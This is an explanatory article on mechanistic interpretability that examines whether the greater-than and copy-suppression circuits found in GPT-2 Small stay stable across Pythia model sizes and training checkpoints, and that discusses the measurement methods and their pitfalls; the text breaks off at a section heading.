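# Stability of the greater-than and copy-suppression mechanisms across model size and training in language models

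## The two mechanisms and what it means for them to be stable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, part by part, what a trained neural network computes. In language models, which continue a text one piece at a time, they have had the most success with small, specific behaviours. One example is the greater-than mechanism, which makes a model given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" favour an ending above 32. Another is copy suppression, which lowers the score of a word that the model was about to repeat.

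Researchers first described both mechanisms in the fully trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. This is limited evidence, because the models people use today are far larger and developers often continue training them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) therefore asked, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, whether such descriptions still hold when a model's size changes or its training continues. The answer depends a good deal on what it means for a mechanism to be stable.

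### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running sum is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to a later one, and its attention pattern determines how much it takes from each. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10, with both counts starting at zero.

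At the last position, the model turns the finished sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the finished vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling step, of amounts that come directly from L10H7, MLP 9 and the other components. Each amount is that component's direct contribution. A component can also affect the logits indirectly, when a later component takes its output as input. Researchers can apply the same scoring step to one component's output alone to see which tokens it raises or lowers, a method called the logit lens.

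A circuit is the subset of heads, MLPs and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers find circuits by interfering with the model. In an ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with an average, and see what changes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred the average because later components may rely on the usual level of an output, and setting it to zero gave noisy results. They also introduced path patching, a more precise method that replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from a different prompt. If MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, path patching can change the signal it sends to the logits without changing the one it sends to MLP 11.

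### How GPT-2 Small compares years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, built their prompts on the sentence about the war. They varied the noun (120 things that can last, such as a dynasty or a pilgrimage), the century, and the last two digits of the start year, from 02 to 98. They left out years like 1700 that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as one token, because in ordinary text those years are never split into "17" and "00". Their main score, the probability difference, is the total probability of all two-digit endings above the start year minus the total for all endings equal to it or below. It ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 Small reaches 81.7%. The model's probabilities jump just above the start year and fall again 15 to 20 years later, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in its training text.

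To find the components responsible, they made a copy of every prompt with the start year changed to end in 01. They then patched in the signal from the copy one component at a time, beginning with the components that feed the logits directly and working back. If a patched component helps with the comparison, it promotes every ending above 01, and the model starts to put probability on wrong endings.

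The greater-than circuit has two stages. In the first, seven attention heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1) attend from the final position to the last two digits of the start year and copy them there. Through the logit lens, the output of these heads spikes on a single token, such as 32 for a war that began in 1732. That token would be a wrong answer, but it gives the later MLPs, which cannot access the start year's position themselves, the number that the end year's last two digits must exceed.

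The MLPs then make the comparison. MLP 8 takes its input from six of the seven heads and acts mainly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct route to the logits reduces performance by 14%, while corrupting its routes through the later MLPs reduces it by 39%. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits only of years after the start year. MLP 9's direct and indirect routes matter about equally (28% and 32%), while MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits directly (56% against 16%). MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first fifty years after the start year, which limits how long the predicted war can last.

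To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the true prompt along the circuit's paths and the 01 twin to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, the score fell to −36.6%. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, and the model cannot do the task without it.

The evidence shows which components take part and what each one adds, but it is less clear how an MLP turns 32 into "everything above 32". MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, most of which make no difference to the task. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern of scores, and its activation only scales that pattern, so no neuron alone can produce a cut-off that moves with the start year. The ten most important neurons together roughly produce one. Hanna and colleagues also found that the vectors entering the MLPs lie in numerical order of start year. Removing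 the dimensions that carry this order changed little, so the comparison does not seem to depend much on it. After a more thorough procedure had erased what a linear readout could recover of the year from the heads' output, the model still scored 64.7%.

The circuit also works on other sentences, but not equally well. It recovers 98.8% of performance when the war "started in the year" and "ended in the year", and 88.9% on a sentence about the price range of a luxury good. On a bare list of rising years it recovers 67.8%, and adding MLP 7 and two more heads raises this to 90.3%. When a prompt says a war ended in 1732 and leaves the last two digits of the start year to be completed, GPT-2 Small uses exactly the same components and wrongly predicts a number above 32. The circuit could solve "17YY is smaller than 17", but the model does not use it there and always repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues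 place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. Later studies of the mechanism across training and model size therefore track the completion of year ranges rather than a general skill with numbers.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, across the full range of the model's training text. Earlier researchers had found similar heads on narrow tasks, where the heads seemed to consistently make the right answer less likely.

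Copy suppression has three steps. After "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends to tokens that the model is already predicting, so at the position of "and" it attends back to "love". Its output then lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. The definition requires all three steps, so a head that lowers the logit of a token the model was not about to repeat is not performing copy suppression.

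Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights alone. McDougall and colleagues computed, for each token in the vocabulary, how L10H7 would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also computed which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given token, and in 95.72% of cases it was that same token. This match was much weaker when they used ordinary input vectors on both sides of the comparison, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because GPT-2 uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output.

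The rest comes from ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of completions on which the head has the greatest effect, which account for half of its improvement to the model's predictions. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample.

To put a figure on how much of L10H7 the account explains, they stripped the head down to the account. From each earlier token they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that same token. They let through only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point, and replaced everything else with averages. Then they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from those of the undamaged model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The yardstick was the gap that opens when the head's entire direct output gives way to its average:

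effect explained = 1 − (gap with the stripped head ÷ gap with the averaged head)

Over a large sample of web text, this came to 76.9%. A head that did only copy suppression in exactly this form would score 100%. Most of the shortfall comes from the restriction on the output, which by itself preserves 81.1%, compared with 95.2% for the restriction on attention. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, the stripped version keeps 88.1% of its effect.

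The percentage covers the head's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its influence on the model's performance. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to predict when the head will act or how strongly in a given context. They do not know why such heads form, but they offer three guesses. The head may curb overconfidence. Without its direct effect, GPT-2 Small goes from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident. The head may instead correct crude copying that earlier layers learn first. Or it may offset a side effect of the shared input and output matrix, which gives the model a built-in tendency to repeat the current token. This last guess cannot be the full explanation, because they also saw weaker copy suppression in models with separate matrices. They proposed testing the copying guess by checking whether these heads form at the same time as copying does across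 saved checkpoints.

### The task used to follow it

It is hard to track how a head changes using ordinary text, and most work on copy suppression during training has instead used one artificial task with a known answer, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is Mary, since John already occurs twice. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small over 100,000 examples. That difference makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases.

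They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. Induction heads also detect it, but in a different way. An induction head normally continues patterns, so after A B … A it raises the logit of B. It relies on previous-token heads, which mark each position with the token that came before. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use the repetition signal to steer the name-mover heads, chiefly L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, away from both Johns. The name-mover heads then attend to Mary and raise its logit.

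Of the two remaining classes, backup name-mover heads contribute little of this kind until the ordinary name-movers are removed. The negative name-mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to Mary but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that they hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues' account fits them without assuming a special purpose: the name-movers have predicted Mary, and Mary occurs earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses it, as it does "love" in the proverb. Here repeating the word is correct, and the head reduces Mary's lead, but not enough to change the top prediction.

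Run by itself, the 26-head circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, but it is not complete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, so the circuit describes only the attention heads' part in the task.

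Later papers differ in how they describe suppression heads. In GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression heads lower the *correct* name on IOI, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, describe copy-suppression heads in general this way. Tigges and colleagues report that in the Pythia models the same type of head lowers the *repeated* name, which helps. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows a "suppressing head", chosen because it lowers the repeated name in the finished model. That head may or may not pass McDougall and colleagues' tests, so "suppressing head" and "copy-suppression head" are best treated as separate labels.

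### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. This effect is called self-repair. After a component is removed, later components change their output and restore part of the behaviour. This happens within a single pass through the model, without any change to the weights.

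Copy suppression produces some of the recovery after the name-movers are ablated, more or less automatically. Without the name-movers, the model predicts Mary less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress and lower Mary's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation, and added up the changes. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total, measured in one model on one narrow task. The backup heads, by contrast, attend to Mary *more* once the name-movers stop copying it, and they raise its logit. Copy suppression doesn't fully explain the negative heads' response, which also depends partly on aspects of the name-movers' output other than the prediction of Mary.

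Gupta and colleagues treat the two effects separately, as release of suppression and backup response. They also define standing suppression, the amount by which the copy-suppression heads lower the correct answer's lead in an undamaged model. If suppression falls to zero after the damage, the release equals the standing suppression, so a model with little standing suppression can recover little this way.

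Self-repair makes it harder to tell whether a head matters. If ablating a head leaves the score intact, the head may still have been important, because other heads may have compensated for its loss. Self-repair could also conceivably be one reason why a model's performance might stay level while a head gradually loses its function in training, though this case differs from ablation because training changes the model's weights.

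### The Pythia models

Finding out when a mechanism appeared and whether larger models also have it requires comparing models of different sizes at different points in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released a family of models for such comparisons. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and were all trained on the same data in the same order. Differences between two sizes at the same training step therefore cannot come from the data.

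| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 1,440 |

Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-160M but fewer heads, which matters for any claim that a mechanism spreads over more heads as models grow.

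Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers just under 300 billion. Each model has 154 public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights): one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. The regular checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and any change between two of them can be seen only by comparing the two. A second set of eight models was trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, with near-duplicate documents removed. That version holds only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

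Two of the differences between Pythia and GPT-2 affect these mechanisms. Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so an MLP cannot use the output of heads in its own layer, whereas a GPT-2 MLP can. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small includes such same-layer connections, from L9H1 to MLP 9 and from L8H8 and L8H11 to MLP 8. A Pythia model can still pass the start year to its MLPs from lower layers, but it cannot reproduce these connections exactly. Pythia also uses separate matrices to embed and unembed tokens, which removes one suggested reason for copy suppression to form.

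### Four things that can stay the same

Tigges and colleagues examined several properties of a mechanism that people tend to conflate when they use a single word like "consistent". The *behaviour* is stable if the model keeps giving the right kind of answer, with a similar probability or logit difference. The *types of component* are stable if the model still has, say, some head that performs copy suppression, whichever head it is. The *particular heads* are stable if the head that did a job at one checkpoint still does it at a later one. The *algorithm* is stable if the steps, and the way each step feeds the next, stay the same.

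A model can keep the same behaviour and algorithm while a different head takes over one of the algorithm's steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 12-layer model scores 80% on the year task at step 40,000. Head L6H2 attends to the last two digits of the start year and carries them to the final position, where MLPs 9 and 10 make later years more likely. Over the next 50,000 steps, L6H2 gradually shifts its attention to the first word of the text, while L7H5, which had done little on this task, begins to attend to the two digits. At step 90,000 the model still scores 80%, and MLPs 9 and 10 still make the comparison using a number brought by a head of the required type. But a researcher who relied on a diagram from step 40,000 and ablated L6H2 at step 90,000 would see no effect and might well conclude that the mechanism had disappeared.

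The behaviour can also stay the same while the algorithm changes. On IOI, one model might detect that John occurs twice and steer its name-mover heads to Mary, while another might copy both names to the output with equal strength and then suppress John. Both answer Mary. Whether they run different algorithms depends on how finely one describes them. "Discard the repeated name and output the other" fits both, but diagrams of which heads feed which would differ. Anyone who claims that an algorithm is stable therefore has to specify the level of description at which it was checked, and the claim is easier to satisfy at a coarser level.

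Only three of the four senses of stability apply when comparing models of different sizes. The fourth, whether particular heads keep their function, applies only to a single model during its training. L7H5 in a model with 160 million parameters and L7H5 in one with 2.8 billion share only a label, because each model started from its own random weights and a head in one has no counterpart in the other.

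## How a mechanism is tracked from one checkpoint to the next

To find out whether a mechanism changes during training, researchers have to take the same measurements at many checkpoints. Later work builds on the design of Tigges and colleagues, who gave four short tasks to seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and recorded how the scores changed over training. For the five models up to 2.8 billion parameters, they also searched for a circuit at each of the 154 checkpoints and tested its attention heads for particular functions, such as copy suppression. Searching Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B would have taken too much compute, so they measured only the behaviour of those two models.

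The team ran one search for each combination of five models, four tasks and 154 checkpoints, or 3,080 searches in total. The experiments took two months on eight graphics processors, and much of the method follows from the need to limit the computation in each search.

Some later studies use fewer checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) uses ten from each of three models in the one-billion-parameter class, close together early in training and further apart later. Gupta and colleagues used eight fixed checkpoints and two chosen ones for each of four Pythia models. Their last two fixed checkpoints, at steps 100,000 and 143,000, are about 90 billion tokens apart. If one head lost a function between those two checkpoints and another took it over, the data might show only the end result.

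### Four tasks and two kinds of score

Each example in the Tigges study pairs a true prompt with a corrupted one that differs in one detail and has a different answer.

| Task | True prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 | logit difference |
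| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | "Paul" becomes "Mary" | 70 | logit difference |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | above 32 | 1732 becomes 1701 | 200 | probability difference |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "keys" becomes "key" | 200 | probability difference |

MLPs perform most of the computation in the pronoun and agreement tasks, so results on these tasks are of little use for studying attention heads, though they add to the evidence on how much circuits change in general.

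In the greater-than example, the probability difference is the total probability of the endings 33 to 99 minus the total probability of the endings 00 to 32. In the IOI example, the logit difference is ln [P(Mary) ÷ P(John)].

A logit difference of 3 and a probability difference of 0.8 are not on the same scale. The logit difference depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two names, so it is 3 whether Mary has 60% and John 3%, or Mary has 0.06% and John 0.003%. The probability difference cannot exceed 1, and it also depends on how much probability the model gives to two-digit endings overall. Suppose a model at an early checkpoint gives such endings only 10% of its probability, with nine-tenths of that on years above 32. Its score is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. If a later checkpoint gives them 90%, split in the same proportion, the score is 0.72. The score rises because the model has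 learned that two digits come next, not because it has become better at comparing years.

The two scores also respond differently to a head that makes the right answer less likely. With only two possible answers, a logit difference of 3 gives the right one a probability of 95.3%. Removing a head that lowers the logit difference by 1 raises this probability to 98.2%, so the head's effect looks small. Tigges and colleagues prefer logits for this reason, but a logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong answer, and the year task has many of each.

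### Finding a circuit cheaply

Path patching can measure each connection's contribution exactly, but every swap of a signal requires a new run of the model. Pythia-160M has 11,467 connections, counting one for each pair of components where the first can feed the second. Testing them one by one, on every prompt and at every checkpoint, would take far too long.

Tigges and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all the swaps from a small, fixed number of runs. For a connection from component *u* to component *v*, the estimate is

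effect ≈ (*u*'s output on the corrupted prompt − *u*'s output on the true prompt) · (slope of the score with respect to *v*'s input)

The outputs are vectors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The slope (or gradient) is the rate at which the score changes when *v*'s input changes very slightly. One backward pass through the model, the same operation that training uses, gives the slopes for all components at once.

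A slope describes only tiny changes, but swapping prompts can change a signal a lot. Attention, for example, often works almost like a switch. Suppose a head's attention to a token follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and its input falls from 5 on the true prompt to −5 on the corrupted one. The attention drops from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of 0.987. But the curve is nearly flat at 5, with a slope of 0.0066, so multiplying the slope by the ten-point change in input gives an estimate of just 0.066, and the method would rank an essential connection as almost useless.

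Tigges and colleagues used the version with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With points at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the estimate in this example becomes 0.991, which is nearly right. The method can still miss a sharp threshold between two of the points. It also gives each connection only a single number, which can't show that a head matters only when another one is missing, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Tigges and colleagues accept that direct patching is more accurate and chose the approximation because it is faster.

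The ranking also depends on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which gradient-based scores varied widely from one input to another. Even with direct patching, the ranking depends on how the prompts are corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two corruption methods on the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, using 300 prompts. Replacing tokens with other tokens picked out L6H9, L7H10, L8H11 and L9H1, all of which Hanna and colleagues had also found. Adding random noise picked out a mostly different set, which shared only L7H10 and L9H1 with the first. Tigges and colleagues replaced tokens throughout, as Hanna and colleagues had, so a change between checkpoints does not come from a change in corruption method.

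Once every connection has an estimate, the search adds connections to the circuit from the largest estimate to the smallest, ignoring the sign. This matters for copy suppression because, as McDougall and colleagues warn, methods that look only for helpful components can leave out the heads that push an answer down. Tigges and colleagues tested each candidate circuit much as Hanna and colleagues had tested theirs, by replacing the signals outside it with those from the corrupted prompt. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's score.

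A binary search found the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of the full model's score, starting with a range from one connection to 5% of the total. In Pythia-160M, by the count above, 5% is 573 connections, so the search would first test a circuit of about 287. If that circuit keeps 80% of the score, the search tries one about half as large, and if not, one about halfway between 287 and 573. About ten tests are enough to find the size. The search assumes that larger circuits always do better, which may not be true when the next connection in the ranking is harmful. There is also no upper limit on the score, so a circuit that leaves out some harmful connections and outscores the full model would pass.

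The 80% rule means little at early checkpoints, because the model can't yet do the task. Dahiya and Blondin report that the released Pythia models' accuracy on IOI reaches its lowest point, well below chance, within the first 3,000 steps. A circuit faithful to the model at that point would also tend to rank the wrong name above the right one. Tigges and colleagues themselves say that circuits from checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

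### Scoring what a head does

A circuit shows which heads matter on a task but not what each one does. To find that out, Tigges and colleagues used a separate test for each function, taking most of the tests from earlier papers.

The induction score is calculated on a sequence in which a segment repeats, such as A B C D A B C D. At the second A, an induction head should attend to the first B, which is three positions back, one less than the segment's length. The score is the head's average attention to positions at this distance. For example, if that attention is 0.9 at the second A, 0.8 at the second B and 0.7 at the second C, the average over these three is 0.8. The previous-token and duplicate-token scores are calculated in the same way at other distances. The previous-token score measures attention one position back, and the duplicate-token score measures attention a full segment back,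 such as from the second A to the first.

These scores measure only where a head attends. A head that attends to the first B but writes something useless would score just as high. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated them, and compared the results with ten ablations of randomly chosen heads in each case. The tasks included IOI and greater-than, and the models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Although the procedure could be applied across models, the circuit it identified in one did not carry over to another. An induction score therefore needs support from an intervention to show that a head contributes to a task.

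The succession score, by contrast, comes from the weights alone. The test computes how much a head would raise or lower each word's logit if the head attended only to a given input word. The inputs are numbers (as digits and as words), days of the week and months. An item counts as correct only if the head raises the true successor's logit more than that of any other word in the test set, and the score is the share of correct items. Suppose the set had three items: 1 → 2, 2 → 3 and 3 → 4. The head gets the first and last right, but given 2, it adds 0.9 to the logit of 3 and 1.1 to the logit of 4, so it scores 2/3. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a head scores 1 even if it raises each successor's logit only slightly more than any other word's.

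A head that only copied its input would score zero, because it would raise 3 more than 4. This limits the score's use for the year task, since the attention heads that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small copy the start year's last two digits. None of the function scores covers the MLPs, which make the comparison. Tigges and colleagues left them out because researchers understand the general behaviour of MLPs much less well than that of these attention heads.

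The copy score measures how often a name-mover head would copy a name if it attended only to that name. The head's output is computed from the model's internal representation of the name after the first MLP, and the score is the share of cases in which the name's logit is among the five highest. Like the succession score, it assumes where the head attends and tests only what the head outputs.

The most demanding test is the copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which McDougall and colleagues used to measure how much of L10H7's effect copy suppression explains. The score is 1 − D_CSPA ÷ D_MA, where D_CSPA is the change in the model's predictions when the head is stripped of everything except copy suppression, and D_MA is the change when the head's output is replaced by its average. If D_CSPA is 0.006 and D_MA is 0.010, the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The score is negative if stripping the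 head changes the predictions more than averaging it does.

The score is a share of the head's effect and doesn't show the effect's size, so it can mislead anyone tracking the head through training. Suppose that at a later checkpoint the same head has a D_MA of 0.001 and a D_CSPA of 0.0003. Its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, but the part of its effect that copy suppression accounts for has shrunk from 0.004 to 0.0007, less than a fifth of what it was.

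Gupta and colleagues selected copy-suppression heads differently, using McDougall and colleagues' two checks on the weights, which need no text. They applied both to a random sample of 2,048 tokens. The OV test, on the head's output, measures the share of tokens that, when the head attends to them, are among the five it lowers most. The QK test, on the head's attention, measures the share that, when the model is predicting them, are among the five the head attends to most. The head's score is the lower of the two shares. For example, a head that passes for 1,700 tokens on the OV test and 900 on the QK test gets 0.83 and 0.44, so it scores 0.44, just below the 0.5 threshold that Gupta and colleagues used for some comparisons. That threshold is strict, because a token would land in the top five by chance at most about once in 400 cases.

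The weight tests need no prompts, so they are quick to repeat at every checkpoint and their results can't depend on the choice of sentences. But they describe what a head would do under idealised conditions. A head may pass both tests and still do very little if earlier layers rarely produce the predictions it responds to. The ablation score is also a ratio, so it would not reveal this, but D_MA on its own would, because it measures the head's actual effect on text. McDougall and colleagues compared the OV result for L10H7 with the head's behaviour on web text. When the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases, not far below the share predicted from the weights. They had less confidence in the attention half of the analysis, because the simplified inputs do not fully capture how the head works in practice.

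In their analysis of training checkpoints, Gupta and colleagues added two prompt-based requirements to the weight tests. A head had to lower the correct name's lead on IOI and attend to that name. Their checkpoint results therefore depend partly on the IOI task. They also set no minimum number of heads for checkpoints, whereas when they compared finished models they always included the two highest-scoring heads, even if one or both scored below 0.5.

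### One head or the sum of many

Scoring every head at every checkpoint produces far too many curves for one graph. Tigges and colleagues reduced the number differently in the two versions of their paper, so the resulting plots show different things.

The August 2024 workshop version follows one head per model for each function. Tigges and colleagues picked the head in the circuit that showed the function earliest in training. This is a reasonable way to see when a function first appears, but a poor way to see whether it lasts, because another head can take over. Suppose that over 50,000 steps L6H2's succession score falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while L7H5's rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The plot would follow L6H2 and show the function almost disappearing, even though L7H5 now performs it. Choosing the earliest head also somewhat favours larger models, because they have more heads and so more chances of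 containing one that develops unusually early. Pythia-2.8B has about seven times as many heads as Pythia-160M.

In the later version, the curve is the sum of the scores of all heads in the circuit, rescaled for each model. In the invented example, the sum is 0.9 both before and after the heads swap, so the plot shows a stable function but not the swap. The sum is also the same for one head with a score of 1 as for ten heads with scores of 0.1. Because it covers only heads in the circuit, it falls when the search leaves a head out, even if that head has not changed. After rescaling, a model whose sum peaks at 0.2 looks the same as one whose sum peaks at 5, so these curves can show when a function develops but not whether it is stronger in larger models.

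Both versions also plot up to five separate heads per function, but only for Pythia-160M. This plot is the only one of the three that can show one head replacing another. The copy-suppression panel in the workshop version is hard to interpret because its axis runs only to 0.006, while Tigges and colleagues required a score above 10% to classify a head as performing copy suppression in their analysis of the IOI algorithm. Unless the plot uses a different scale, no head in it would qualify.

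### Comparing the circuits themselves

Function scores apply only to functions that someone already knows how to test for. To measure change more generally, Tigges and colleagues compared the lists of heads and MLPs in the circuits from different checkpoints, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = components in both circuits ÷ components in at least one

Two circuits of 20 components that share 15 have 25 distinct components in total, so their similarity is 15/25 = 0.6, even though three-quarters of each circuit is the same. The measure also depends on circuit size. If a circuit grows from 20 components to 40 and keeps all of the original ones, its similarity to the earlier version is 20/40 = 0.5.

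A given similarity score is less likely to arise by chance in a large model than in a small one, because the large model has more components. Pythia-70M has 54 attention heads and MLPs, so two random circuits of 20 components each would have a similarity of about 0.23. Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so the similarity would be about 0.01. Larger models also tend to have larger circuits, which offsets part of this difference.

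To bring out longer trends, Tigges and colleagues smoothed the values over time. They describe an exponentially weighted average, in which earlier checkpoints count for less and less, but the formula they print is

smoothed value = 0.5 × previous value + 0.5 × current value

The smoothing formula, as printed, averages the similarity at only two checkpoints, the current one and the one before it. If the similarity runs 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, the smoothed values from the second checkpoint on are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. A true exponential average would use the previous smoothed value rather than the previous raw one and give 0.8, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.725, so the brief drop would fade more slowly. Either method turns a sharp change at one checkpoint into a shallower change over several. Tigges and colleagues also made an unsmoothed comparison of each circuit with the final one, which fluctuates more.

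Even a large drop may not reflect any change in how the model does the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five fully trained Pythia models on a simple copying task, in which the model sees A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They used tokens of different frequencies in the training data and repeated the search three times for each condition. The circuits differed between conditions and between repeated searches under the same condition. But a circuit from one condition generally worked in the others, and in the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

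Their tests could detect real differences, since the same procedure found differences in both circuits and function among six small transformers trained to follow two rules that used separate groups of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different search method from the Tigges study, removing connections by direct patching, so the circuits in the Tigges study may not vary by the same amount. The general problem still applies, because a model can have several sets of connections that are each enough for a task, and a search may return a different one each time. A better test of change during training would apply the circuit from step 40,000 to the model at step 90,000 and check whether it still keeps 80% of the score.

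Comparing components can also overstate how similar two circuits are, because circuits with exactly the same heads and MLPs have a similarity of 1 even if those components are connected differently. Tigges and colleagues therefore also calculated a weighted similarity for the connections.

### When two measures disagree about a head

Sometimes the measurements conflict even for a single head. *Ghost Heads Across Training* reports such a case in OLMo-3-7B on arithmetic and mathematical word problems. The study followed the model through pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning, and measured the importance of heads in two ways. Greedy patching tests whether restoring a head's signal makes the correct answer the model's top choice again. Distributional patching measures how much restoring the signal changes the model's probabilities as a whole.

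The two measures agreed on most components, but some attention heads, the "ghost heads" of the title, scored high on the greedy measure and had almost no effect on the distribution. These heads were most prominent when the training objective changed and became less prominent as each phase continued. Mid-training removed most of the disagreement, and reinforcement learning didn't bring it back. The same pattern appeared in three model families.

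The greedy measure checks only whether the model's top choice is correct, so it can show a head losing its role when the head's effect has not changed. Suppose that on a corrupted prompt the correct answer has a probability of 30% and a wrong one has 31%. Restoring one head's signal raises the correct answer to 32%, making it the top choice. The greedy measure records a full recovery, although the probability has risen by only two percentage points. Later in training, the wrong answer has fallen to 20%. The head still adds two percentage points, but the correct answer was already the top choice without it, so the greedy measure records no effect.

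The logit and probability differences in the Pythia studies avoid this error because they change gradually, but the studies' cut-offs can produce a similar one. A head whose copy-suppression score falls from 10.1% to 9.9% loses its classification, and a connection barely included in the 80% circuit at one checkpoint may be left out at the next. Showing that such a head has lost its function would require a second measurement that changes with the first, such as a clear drop in the effect of ablating it.

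## When the year comparison appears during training

The Pythia models learn to complete year ranges very early in training. Tigges and colleagues tested seven of them on the greater-than task, and scores began to rise after just over 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Once a model had begun to learn the task, its score hardly fell, and all but the smallest, Pythia-70M, ended at about the same score. When Xu tested the fully trained Pythia-1B, its top prediction was a two-digit number greater than the last two digits of the start year on 99.6% of prompts.

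### Larger models do not learn it sooner

Earlier studies had found that larger models learn some tasks faster, so Tigges and colleagues were surprised to find a limit, which they put at 160 million parameters for the year task. Models of that size and above all learned the task at roughly the same rate, including Pythia-12B, which is 75 times as large as Pythia-160M. Using accuracies that Pythia's developers had recorded during training, they also found that extra size sped up learning less and less as the models grew on four multiple-choice benchmarks (SciQ, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC Easy).

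They suggest that this may fit the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory in which models learn skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training data. All the Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so they meet year ranges equally often and would learn to complete them at about the same time. This explanation can't be tested with the Pythia models alone, because the test requires models whose training text contains year ranges more or less often.

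Because the training text is shared, the curves also do not independently confirm one another. One stretch of text with many dates could in principle set the timing for every size. Each curve comes from a single training run, and repeated runs would show how much the timing varies by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten Pythia runs with different seeds at each size, though its example task is repeating a sequence rather than comparing years.

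### What forms first

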